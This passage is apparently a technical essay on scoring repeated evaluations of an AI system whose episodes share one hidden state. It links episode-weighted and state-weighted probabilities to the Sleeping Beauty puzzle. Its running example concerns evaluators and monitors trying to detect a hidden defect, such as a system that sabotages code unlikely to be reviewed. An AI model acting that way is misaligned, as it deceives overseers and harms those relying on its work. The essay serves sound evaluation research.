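# How to score repeated evaluations of an AI system that share one underlying state

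## The evaluator, the hidden state and the episodes

Developers and outside testers learn about an AI system mostly by running it many times, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Each time, they set a task, record what the system does and grade the record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, a transcript is the complete record of the trial, and a grader is the logic that scores it. The word *episode* covers a trial, a transcript or a whole test session.

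Often the important question is whether a system has a hidden defect, such as a habit of sabotaging code that nobody is likely to review, rather than what it did in one episode. Whether the defect is present is the system's *state*, and it stays the same in every episode. An *evaluator*, either a person or another AI model, reads the episodes and reports a probability that the system has the defect. A score then measures how good that probability was. If ten episodes come from one system, all ten scores depend on the same state, so it is not obvious that they should count as ten separate scores.

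### A running example

Suppose a developer has a large stock of AI systems, one in ten of which has a defect, so the prior probability of a defect is π = 0.1. Let S = 1 for a defective system and S = 0 for a sound one. The developer gives every system one test session and orders nine follow-up sessions if a monitor finds any anomalies. If the monitor never errs, a sound system gets n0 = 1 episode and a defective one gets n1 = 10.

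In each episode the developer asks an evaluator for q, the probability that this system has the defect. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the evaluator knows nothing about the monitor's findings and that the transcripts of sound and defective systems look alike.

Among a hundred such systems, ten have the defect, but those ten account for 100 of the 190 episodes. An episode count that depends on the state in this way is an *informative episode count*. This is not unusual, because auditors rerun systems that look odd and have no reason to rerun ones that behave well.

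The evaluator's information about the other episodes also matters. An *isolated evaluator* sees each episode alone, with no information about its position or what came before, as when each transcript goes to a fresh copy of a grading model. A *remembering evaluator* has both pieces of information.

### What to report, and how certain an average is

It is easy to confuse what probability the evaluator should report with how certain an average over the repeated episodes is. A small change to the example shows the difference.

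Suppose the developer removes the monitor and gives every system ten episodes. Summing the ten losses multiplies the expected loss of any constant report by ten, so the best report stays the same. But the ten episodes may still be nearly identical, in which case treating them as ten separate measurements of the system's failure rate would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

If the earlier rule applies again, with one episode for a sound system and ten for a defective one, and a system's runs are independent given their shared state, then no run is redundant any more. But the reported probability with the lowest expected loss can still move away from 0.1, and it rises to about 0.53 if the losses are summed over all episodes. Widening the confidence interval does not correct this shift.

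### What the runs have in common

Episodes of one system share its weights and any dispositions it acquired in training. They usually also share a task, a prompt template, an environment and a grader. Each of these makes the outcomes more alike, but only some of that similarity is evidence about the defect.

In the running example, the state is a fact about the weights and dispositions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly frames safety testing as a choice between two hypotheses about a latent safety state, one of acceptable risk and one of elevated risk. Kaur argues that a measured harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to elicit harm, what their scoring rule counts as harm, which threats they had in mind and how they sampled their trials, so a change in any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the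 same. For an evaluator who wants to know about the model, these four are nuisance factors. Ten sessions that use the same elicitation procedure share its blind spots, so all ten may come back clean because the procedure misses the same problem each time.

A broken task can also make a capable agent look incapable. Anthropic warns that with frontier models, a pass rate of zero over many trials most often points to a broken task rather than an incapable agent. In one example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks, the instructions ask for a script without specifying a file path, but the tests check for it at one particular path. A hundred failures on that task are good evidence about the task but almost none about the agent. For the engineer who maintains the test suite, though, the fault in the task is the hidden state to be inferred.

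Templates are a milder case of the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model tends to get the questions on a given rule all right or all wrong. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates three sources of variation in whether a model answers correctly: the difficulty of the item, the wording of the prompt, and the run. An evaluator can reduce the variation from wording by averaging over more wordings. But according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the variation from the sampling temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method shrinks only when the evaluator averages across differently designed evaluations, and more runs of the same design do not reduce it.

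The environment in which an evaluation runs can affect its scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that held the Claude model, the surrounding software and the tasks constant and varied only the computing resources, in six steps from strict limits to no limits. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the extremes. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the agent try approaches that tight limits rule out, which changed the test itself. The engineers also noticed that pass rates drifted with the time of day, though they did not measure this formally. Runs from a single evening would share that drift.

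*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) models a benchmark score as a sum of effects of the system, the item, the judge and the run, plus their interactions. One of these interactions is a judge's particular leniency or harshness towards a particular system. Adding items, the usual way to extend testing, does not reduce this effect, which shrinks only when more judges are used.

A workable way to sort these cases is to ask whether replacing the shared thing would change the true answer. Replacing the grader doesn't change whether the system has the defect, so the grader is a nuisance. The software that lets a model act as an agent is harder to classify. It is a nuisance if the question is about the model, but part of the system if the question is about the product that users will get. In the second case, a defect that appears only when the model is combined with that software is a real defect.

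### Scoring a reported probability

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no state the two common ones, written as losses in the manner of the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), are

Brier loss: (q − S)²

Log loss: −S log q − (1 − S) log(1 − q)

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared form in 1950, and the logarithmic one dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. The standard account is by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never expect a better score from some other report than from the true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. (Gneiting and Raftery write scores as rewards to maximise, so their signs are the reverse of those here.)

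That the Brier loss is strictly proper takes three lines. Let p be the evaluator's true belief that S = 1. The expected loss from reporting q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The evaluator cannot change p(1 − p), and the squared term is zero only at q = p, so the honest report is the unique best one under the Brier loss. With p = 0.1, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a report of 0 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5. For the log loss, the slope of the expected loss in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the honest report is again the unique best one. The two losses treat confident mistakes differently. If the evaluator reports 0 and the system turns out to have the defect, the Brier loss is 1 and the log loss is infinite.

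Some natural-looking losses fail the test. Under the absolute loss |q − S|, an evaluator who believes the probability of a defect is 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.18 from reporting 0.1 and 0.10 from reporting 0, so denying the defect outright is the better strategy.

Strict propriety is a property of one loss on one outcome, and combining losses can remove it. A sum of a fixed number of strictly proper scores is still strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. Skill scores, which divide a forecaster's average improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, are generally not proper, even when the underlying rule is. In the running example, the number of losses in the sum is uncertain, because there is one if the system is sound and ten if it is defective. The guarantee for fixed sums therefore does not cover their total, even though each loss is strictly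 proper.

### Correlated runs and their effective number

The certainty of an average calls for different tools, and most of them come from survey statistics. Suppose runs fall into groups, for example all the runs on one task or all the runs of one system. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups:

ρ = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

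At ρ = 0, runs from the same group are no more alike than runs from different groups. At ρ = 1, every run in a group gives the same result, so a second run from the same group adds no information.

Now take the mean of m runs from one group, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum consists of m variances, σ² each, and m(m − 1) covariances, ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the expression that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies to people's ratings of AI answers:

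variance of the mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent runs would give σ²/m. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective number of runs*, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For ten runs at ρ = 0.74, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the ten runs give as much information as 10/7.66, or about 1.3, independent runs. A confidence interval that treats all ten as independent is too narrow by a factor of about 2.8. The value 0.74 is about the median that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* for repeated runs of language models on the same coding problem (0.744).

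More runs barely help here, because the effective number of independent runs can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.35. Even at ρ = 0.1, it takes nine runs to match five independent ones and 81 to match nine, and no number of runs can match more than ten.

When groups differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish in replacing m with the average group size, as a reasonable approximation. The approximation is poor for the running example, where groups of one and ten average 1.9 episodes. At ρ = 0.74, that average gives a design effect of about 1.7, but adding up the variances group by group gives about 4.5, because more than half of the episodes are in groups of ten. Even the 4.5 figure assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its outcomes, which is false in the example.

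Treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent replicates is an old mistake, which the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the warning against it from Hurlbert's work to language-model evaluation, where the usual advice is now to average within each question and then compute the standard error across those averages.

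That advice suits only people who want to generalise to new questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds error that rerunning the test cannot remove. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only error is the variation between runs on the same question. Zhou and colleagues found that ignoring this distinction and pooling all runs into one interval made the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

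An evaluator who wants to infer a hidden state needs to use the correlation that remains among runs with the same state in these formulas, because that correlation measures the redundancy. The overall correlation also includes the signal the evaluator is looking for. If defective systems fail often and sound ones rarely, runs of the same system will be strongly correlated for that reason alone. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, separated the two. They had language models judge repeatedly whether an answer agreed with a reference, so the hidden state was whether it really did, and computed the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. It was still high in both groups, so the repeated ratings were far from independent even given the true state.

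A design with one run per group reveals none of this, because stable differences between groups look the same as chance variation within them. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, and consider telling the two apart a better reason for repetition than the small gain in precision.

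## What an evaluator without memory should report under three scoring rules

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) poses the smallest problem of the same kind as the running example. Researchers put a volunteer, Sleeping Beauty, to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she cannot tell whether she is awake for the first or second time. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

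Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake. Others answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. This dispute over the rational credence is separate from the narrower question of which report has the lowest expected loss if someone scores her every time she wakes. The narrower question has a definite answer, which depends on how the scorer combines the losses.

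Beauty is an isolated evaluator, the coin is the hidden state, and each waking is an episode. Tails, the outcome with more episodes, corresponds to the defect, so π = 1/2, n1 = 2 and n0 = 1.

### Adding the losses, or averaging them within each state

Let L(q, 1) be the loss from reporting q when the system has the defect, and L(q, 0) the loss from the same report when the system is sound. An isolated evaluator who learns nothing from the transcripts has no basis for treating one episode differently from another, so q is the same every time. A defective system then produces n1 copies of L(q, 1), and a sound one produces n0 copies of L(q, 0). Under summed scoring the expected loss is

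πn1 L(q, 1) + (1 − π)n0 L(q, 0)

Dividing this by the expected number of episodes, πn1 + (1 − π)n0, does not move the minimum, and it makes the two weights add up to one:

w L(q, 1) + (1 − w) L(q, 0), where w = πn1 / (πn1 + (1 − π)n0)

An evaluator who reports on a single episode and assigns probability w to the defect being present would have the same expected loss. Since L is strictly proper, only q = w minimises this loss. The same holds for any strictly proper loss, including the Brier loss and the log loss.

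Per-state averaging removes the counts. The average of n1 identical losses is just that loss, so the expected loss is

π L(q, 1) + (1 − π) L(q, 0)

and the best report is q = π.

In the running example, summed scoring gives w = (0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and per-state averaging gives 0.10. For Beauty, summed scoring gives probabilities of 2/3 for tails and 1/3 for heads, and per-state averaging gives 1/2 for each.

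Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, used the Brier loss to derive both of Beauty's answers for the probability of heads, 1/3 and 1/2. Her expected total loss is 1/3 if she reports 1/3 and 3/8 if she reports 1/2. If the scorer instead averages her losses within each outcome of the coin, 1/2 is the better report, with an expected loss of 1/4 compared with 5/18 for 1/3. Kierland and Monton consider it permissible to minimize either the total or the average. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, derives the same two answers for any strictly proper measure of accuracy.

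The choice of scoring rule matters more in the running example. Under summed scoring with the Brier loss, the expected loss per system is 0.47 for a report of 0.53 and 0.82 for a report of 0.10. Under per-state averaging, it is 0.27 for a report of 0.53 and 0.09 for a report of 0.10. An evaluator who optimises for the wrong rule therefore has nearly twice the lowest achievable expected loss under summed scoring, and three times the lowest under per-state averaging.

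In *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, Kim replies to Kierland and Monton that a credence of 1/2 is irrational even for someone who wants a low average loss. Kim judges a credence by whether another credence beats it under the possible current chances, not by its expected loss under the prior. The objection therefore concerns rationality and does not change the arithmetic above.

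### When repetition changes the best report

The formula for w is easier to read in odds, the probability of a defect divided by the probability of none:

w / (1 − w) = [π / (1 − π)] × (n1 / n0)

Summed scoring multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two episode counts. In the running example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is ten, so the odds become 10 to 9. If both states are repeated equally often (n1 = n0), the ratio is one and the best report under both rules is π, as in the earlier case where every system got ten episodes.

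If chance affects how many episodes a system gets, the same derivation holds with expected counts in place of n1 and n0. Real monitors make mistakes, so suppose the monitor finds anomalies in 80 percent of defective systems and 20 percent of sound ones, and the developer still orders nine follow-up sessions whenever it finds one. A defective system then gets 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2 episodes on average, and a sound one gets 2.8. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.9, and the best report under summed scoring falls from 0.53 to 0.25. A monitor that flagged both kinds of system equally often would cause no shift, even though some systems would have ten episodes and others one.

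So far the evaluator has learned nothing from the transcripts. Kierland and Monton point out that the problem can arise even if Beauty's wakings feel different. In one of their variants, she wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, but does not know which colour goes with which day. She can tell the two wakings apart, but she learns nothing about the coin from the colour, and the problem is unchanged.

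If the transcripts do carry evidence, the evaluator should give different reports for different transcripts, and the ratio of counts still multiplies the odds. Suppose a kind of transcript is three times as common among the episodes of defective systems as among those of sound ones. Under per-state averaging, seeing it raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/9, a report of 0.25. Under summed scoring, it raises them from 10/9 to 30/9, a report of 0.77. The evidence triples the odds in both cases, and the reports differ only because the starting odds differ.

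### Which episodes belong in a state's average

The result of per-state averaging depends on which episodes go into each average, even though the method seems immune to the counts. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, found this by comparing versions of the Sleeping Beauty story that other philosophers had treated as interchangeable. The versions differ in when the researchers erase her memory, and so in whether she wakes on Wednesday, after the experiment, with no memory of the days before. If she does, Schwarz's averaging rule includes her Wednesday belief in the average, even though she knows what day it is on Wednesday. Applying the rule to three published versions, Ackermans gets best credences in heads of 1/3, 3/7 and 1/2.

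If the coin lands heads, Beauty has one waking at which she is unsure and then a Wednesday waking at which she knows the day, so the uncertain waking has half the weight in the average. If the coin lands tails, she is unsure at both wakings in the average, so they have all the weight. The two outcomes are equally likely, so her uncertain reports carry weights of 1/2 for heads and 1 for tails, and the best credence in heads is 1/3.

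An evaluator could face the same problem. Suppose the developer adds a final session to every system's record, in which the evaluator learns the verdict and then reports it, with a loss of zero. These reports are trivial, but they count in the averages. Blind reports are now one in two for a sound system and ten in eleven for a defective one. This multiplies the prior odds of a defect, 1/9, by (10/11)/(1/2), and the best blind report rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

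Easy episodes can also push the report the other way. In an extreme case from Ackermans, tails leads to a million wakings, but Beauty immediately learns what day it is on all except the first two. Under the rule, her best credence in heads on those two is about 0.999998, because nearly all the weight of the tails average falls on days when she cannot be wrong. Ackermans fixes the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, which restores 1/2 in all three versions of the story. For the developer, the equivalent fix is to leave the closing sessions out of the average, which makes 0.10 the best report again.

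### Pooled averaging over a batch

The third rule, pooled averaging, adds up the losses of every episode in a batch of several systems and divides by the total number of episodes. An analyst who puts one transcript on each row of a table and takes the mean of the loss column is using this rule. Pooled averaging is not equivalent to summing, because the number of episodes depends on how many systems in the batch have the defect, so the divisor varies with what the evaluator is uncertain about.

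Let A be the share of a batch's episodes that come from defective systems. The batch's mean loss is

A L(q, 1) + (1 − A) L(q, 0)

The evaluator does not know A in advance. Taking the expectation replaces A with its expected value, and by strict propriety the best report is that expected value. If the batch contains k systems, D of them defective, then

best q = expected value of n1 D / [n1 D + n0 (k − D)]

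With one system in the batch, A is 1 if the system is defective and 0 if it is sound, so the expected value of A is π and pooled averaging is the same as per-state averaging.

Two repetitions of Beauty's experiment are enough for the rules to give different answers. With probability 1/4 both coins land heads, and all of her wakings follow heads. With probability 1/2 the coins differ, and one waking in three follows heads. With probability 1/4 both land tails, and no waking follows heads. The best credence in heads is 1/4 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/12. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, got the same 5/12 without a scoring rule. He divided the probability of each of the four possible results of the two tosses equally among its wakings, then added up the shares of the wakings that follow heads. With many repetitions, such as 3,000, his method gives approximately 1/3.

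For two systems in the running example, there is a probability of 0.81 that neither has the defect, and then no episode comes from a defective system. There is a probability of 0.18 that one of them has it, and then ten episodes in eleven do. With the remaining probability of 0.01, all of them do. The best report is 0.18 × 10/11 + 0.01, or about 0.17. The same calculation for larger batches gives these values:

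| Systems or coin tosses in the batch | Best report of a defect, running example | Best credence in heads, Sleeping Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| No limit | 0.53 | 0.33 |

As the batch grows, the proportion of defective systems settles near π and the total number of episodes becomes nearly predictable. Dividing by a nearly constant number hardly affects the best report, so the best report under pooled averaging approaches the one under summed scoring. They converge more slowly in the running example than in Beauty's case, because defects are rare and each one adds ten episodes. For large batches, the remaining gap is about 1.2 divided by the number of systems, or about 0.012 for a hundred systems and 0.001 for a thousand.

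A mean loss over a whole dataset therefore behaves almost like summed scoring, provided that the transcripts come from many systems. Batch size here is the number of systems, so ten thousand transcripts of two systems are a batch of two. Multiplying every count in the example by 100, to give a sound system 100 episodes and a defective one 1,000, would not change the table, because only the ratio of the counts enters the formula.

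How an analyst groups the data can also change the best report. Suppose the developer tests a thousand systems, takes the mean loss of each group of ten, and then averages the hundred means. Each group has its own divisor, so the best report is 0.40, the value for ten systems. With a single mean over all the transcripts, the best report would be about 0.53.

### What the higher number is right about

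An evaluator is *calibrated* if the defect is present in 53 percent of the cases where it reports 0.53, and likewise for its other reports. A case can be either an episode or a system. In the running example, 100 of the 190 episodes come from defective systems, so reporting 0.53 in every episode is calibrated per episode. But only ten of the hundred systems are defective, so the same report is far too high when each system counts as one case.

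This follows from a general result proved in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models. Under a proper loss, a model is calibrated on a distribution if and only if no small adjustment of its outputs, within a given family, would lower its expected loss on that distribution. Summed scoring uses a distribution that weights every episode equally, while per-state averaging uses one that weights every system equally, so each rule rewards calibration on its own distribution.

 

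According to *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), however, a predictor that always gives the average is calibrated and can still be inaccurate. A constant 0.53 does not distinguish one system from another. The paper also notes that if training can reach only a limited class of predictors, the predictor with the lowest loss may be badly calibrated, even when the class contains perfectly calibrated ones. A grading model trained on summed losses may therefore report neither 0.53 nor 0.10.

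The two shares can differ without any amnesia. Ismael's *Sleeping Beauty Without Self-location and Without Chance?* describes a student, Slacker Bob, who guesses every answer on a true-or-false test and is as likely to be right as wrong. His teacher builds a second test in which each question he got right appears once and each one he got wrong appears more often, say twice. About a third of the second test then consists of questions he got right, although he got half of the original questions right. Both figures are correct, but a teacher grading the original test would use one half.

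*A Little Reflection about the Sleeping Beauty Problem* (Barbosa, 2023), a short preprint defending 1/2, argues that the per-waking share is a ratio of expectations and not a probability. The share is the expected number of episodes from defective systems divided by the expected number of all episodes. But it is also the probability of a different event. If a reviewer draws one transcript at random from the developer's 190, the probability that it came from a defective system is 100/190.

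It is a mistake to read that number as the probability that a system has the defect. A developer who withheld every system with a reported probability above 0.5 would withhold all one hundred, including ninety sound ones. A developer who used the reports to plan repairs would expect about 53 defective systems and find ten.

### Converting one probability into the other

If the evaluator has reported the summed optimum q and the counts are known, dividing the odds by n1/n0 recovers the state-weighted probability p:

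p = q n0 / [q n0 + (1 − q) n1]

With q = 10/19, n1 = 10 and n0 = 1, this gives 0.10. It also works for reports updated on evidence, and converts the 0.77 from the earlier transcript back to 0.25.

*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) derives the general form of this correction for classifiers whose designers deliberately give errors on one class more weight. The method calculates how the weighted loss distorts an optimal report, then inverts that distortion. The corrected scores are calibrated if and only if the original scores were optimal for the weighted loss. Unequal episode counts act as such weights, even if nobody intended them to.

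If an evaluator ignored the scoring rule and reported its honest estimate of 0.10 for the system, the formula would wrongly change that report to 0.01. Small pooled batches need a smaller correction because pooling shifts their reports less. With two systems in the running example, pooled averaging multiplies the prior odds by about 1.9, which gives a report of 0.17. Dividing the odds by the full ratio of ten would turn that report into 0.02.

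The developer can't work out the probability of a defect from the report without knowing the ratio n1/n0. A report of 0.53 is consistent with a prior of 0.10 if defective systems get ten times as many episodes as sound ones, a prior of 0.53 if both get the same number, and a prior of 0.90 if sound systems get about eight times as many. If the developer can only guess the ratio, the corrected probability is also rough. It is 0.18 for an assumed ratio of 5 and 0.05 for a ratio of 20.

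The ratio can be hard to find because test records show how many episodes each system had but not which systems were defective. To estimate n1 and n0, the developer needs a sample of systems whose true state it has established some other way. The correction also has to use the ratio that the evaluator used in forming its report. A grading model trained on summed losses learns the ratio in its training data, so the correction still has to use that ratio if the developer later changes the rule for ordering follow-up sessions.

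Per-state averaging avoids the conversion if the developer can apply it from the start. The developer divides each loss by the number of blind episodes its system had. This requires only a record of which episodes belong to which system, not knowledge of how the counts depend on the defect.

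## Whether the state-weighted or the episode-weighted probability is the right one

The scoring rules don't determine which probability an isolated evaluator should believe. In the running example, the probability that the system has a defect could be 0.10 (state-weighted) or 0.53 (episode-weighted). In the dispute over Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads, *halfers* defend 1/2 and *thirders* defend 1/3.

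### The arguments for 1/3 and for 1/2

Elga argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. She could be in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails situations are equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday in either case and could toss the fair coin that evening. The two Monday situations are therefore equally likely too, so each of the three, including the only heads situation, has a probability of 1/3.

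David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new and relevant evidence can change a credence. Beauty already knew on Sunday that she would wake, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2.

Lewis agreed with Elga that the days are equally likely given tails, so the 1/2 for tails splits into 1/4 for Monday and 1/4 for Tuesday. If the researchers now tell Beauty that it is Monday, she can rule out the tails-and-Tuesday case, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, even though the fair coin may not have been tossed yet. Barlow (2025) reports in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* that nearly all later authors found it unsatisfactory. Some halfers, known as *double halfers*, keep the credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns the day, but they have to change the usual definition of conditional probability to do so.

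The problem can be large, as the running example shows. An isolated evaluator that reasons as Lewis did gives 0.9 to a sound system and 0.1 to a defective one, and spreads the 0.1 evenly over the ten possible sessions. If it then learns that it is reading a first session, its probability of a defect falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. But every system gets a first session, and ten of the hundred first sessions come from defective systems. An evaluator that reasons as Elga did starts at 0.53 and, on learning the same thing, drops to 0.10, which matches the frequency.

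Groisman (2008), in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare*, argued that the two camps answer different questions. In his example, a machine tosses a fair coin many times, adding one green ball to a box for each heads and two red balls for each tails. The probability that a given toss adds a green ball is 1/2, and the probability that a ball drawn from the full box is green is 1/3. Likewise, Beauty can give probability 1/2 to a toss landing heads and 1/3 to her present waking being a heads waking. Groisman thinks the researchers are asking about the waking.

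The distinction is sound and matches the one between state-weighted and episode-weighted probabilities. But the 1/3 figure depends on the box holding the results of many tosses. After one toss, the box holds either one green ball or two red ones, so a random draw gives green with probability 1/2. After two tosses, the probability is 5/12, the value found earlier for pooled averaging over two experiments. Since Beauty goes through only one toss, the analogy does not by itself establish that her credence should be 1/3. It fits the developer better, because a hundred systems correspond to many tosses.

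### Principles that cannot all hold

Barlow, a mathematician, puts both positions on one probability space, whose points combine a result of the coin with a day. An outside observer assigns probabilities only to the coin, while Beauty must also assign them to the day. Apart from a mild condition on impossible events, Barlow considers these principles:

- *Indifference*: given which wakings take place, Beauty thinks each of them equally likely to be the present one.
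- *Equivalent information*: if Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads matches that of an outside observer who has checked that she is awake on Monday.
- The *Principal Principle*, adapted from Lewis: before she learns the day, her credence in heads matches the outside observer's.

Let a be the probability of heads and Monday, and b the probability of tails and Monday, so the probability of tails and Tuesday is 1 − a − b. Indifference requires a + 2b = 1, equivalent information requires a = b, and the Principal Principle requires a = 1/2. Any two of these equations have a solution, but no values of a and b satisfy all three.

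| Principles kept | Heads on waking | Monday on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, equivalent information | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Indifference, Principal Principle | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Equivalent information, Principal Principle | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Elga's position is in the top row and Lewis's is in the middle row. In the bottom row, Beauty wakes up certain that it is Monday, a position few people accept.

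Barlow proves that no probability satisfies all the principles unless every outcome with any wakings has the same number of them. An evaluator therefore faces no dispute when n1 = n0. When the counts differ, keeping indifference and equivalent information requires weighting each outcome by its expected number of wakings, which is how the weight w arose under summed scoring.

This shows that both 1/3 and 1/2 belong to consistent probability assignments, but not which principle to give up. Barlow considers the halfers' difficulties more serious, partly because of an example by the philosopher John Pittard. Four people go to sleep, and a random draw makes one of them the Waker. Three times that night, the experimenters wake the Waker with a different partner each time, let the two talk, and then erase their memories. Suppose A and B are awake together. By symmetry, each should think it equally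 likely that she or the other is the Waker. But a halfer keeps her original 1/4 for herself, which leaves 3/4 for the other person, so two halfers can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. Pittard accepts this consequence and remains a halfer.

Thirders have an awkward case too, Nick Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher. Two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but one implies vastly more observers. Thirder reasoning makes the philosopher almost certain of the larger universe before anyone has made an observation. Similarly, a thirder evaluator might know that a defective system gets a million sessions and a sound one gets a single session. Before reading any transcript, it reports a probability of about 0.99999 that the system has a defect. This is less absurd than the cosmological case if the developer has many systems, because nearly all the transcripts then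 come from defective ones. If there is only one system, there may be no such collection of transcripts, and the case is then closer to the cosmological one, which has only one universe.

### What a bet can show

Betting seems like a way to settle which probability is right, since a wrong credence ought to lose money. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty can buy one for £x each time she wakes. She cannot tell her wakings apart, so she buys a ticket every time or never.

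If the bookmaker settles every ticket, she makes 2(1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads. Her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

and she breaks even at x = 2/3. This price corresponds to a probability of 1/3 for heads. If the bookmaker settles only one ticket per experiment, however many times she wakes, her expected gain is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and she breaks even at x = 1/2. In the running example, a ticket on the defect breaks even at £0.53 when the bookmaker settles one for every episode, and at £0.10 when he settles one for every system.

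Armstrong gets the same two prices by changing what Beauty cares about instead of how the bet is settled. If she adds up the gains of her Monday and Tuesday selves, she pays up to £2/3, and if she averages them, up to £1/2. The price under averaging also depends on who else is included. It rises to £0.57 with one other person whose welfare she counts equally, to £0.65 with ten, and approaches £2/3 with a very large population. As the batch grows, the best report under pooled averaging shifts in the same way.

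Even with the settlement fixed, a price does not reveal a credence. A *causal* decision theorist considers only what her choice brings about, so she looks at the ticket in hand. An *evidential* decision theorist also treats her choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking, so if the coin landed tails she expects to hold two tickets. When the bookmaker settles every ticket, their highest acceptable prices are:

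| Credence in tails | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (halfer) | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 2/3 (thirder) | £0.67 | £0.80 |

A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both pay up to the break-even price of £0.67. A causal halfer turns down profitable tickets at £0.60. An evidential thirder buys losing tickets at £0.75 because she counts the extra waking twice, in her credence and in her winnings. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, uses bets and scoring rules to argue that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. On this view, the right credence depends on an older dispute about rational choice, and Beauty's bets cannot settle that dispute.

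*Dutch books*, sets of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss, do not decide the matter either. On Sunday, a causal halfer accepts a bet that wins $9 on tails and loses $8 on heads. At each waking, she accepts another that wins $7 on heads and loses $6 on tails. In total, she loses $1 on heads and $3 on tails.

Schwarz constructs a Dutch book against thirders. The Sunday bet wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails, and the later bet loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The bookmaker offers the later bet at every waking but settles it only once, and on tails only if Beauty accepts both times. A thirder who is confident that she would accept at the other waking takes the later bet too, and loses $1 in total however the coin lands. In the Dutch book against halfers, the bookmaker instead settles at every waking. Armstrong likewise objects that Dutch-book arguments for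 1/3 make a particular assumption about how much Beauty's selves value one another.

### The recent exchange about accuracy

Schwarz defends 1/2, although he agrees that Beauty's evidence, taken alone, supports heads to degree 1/3. He argues that a rational belief need not always match one's current evidence, because earlier beliefs matter too. Beauty's difficulty is that she may lose information. He therefore asks which way of updating she would expect, on Sunday, to produce the most accurate beliefs.

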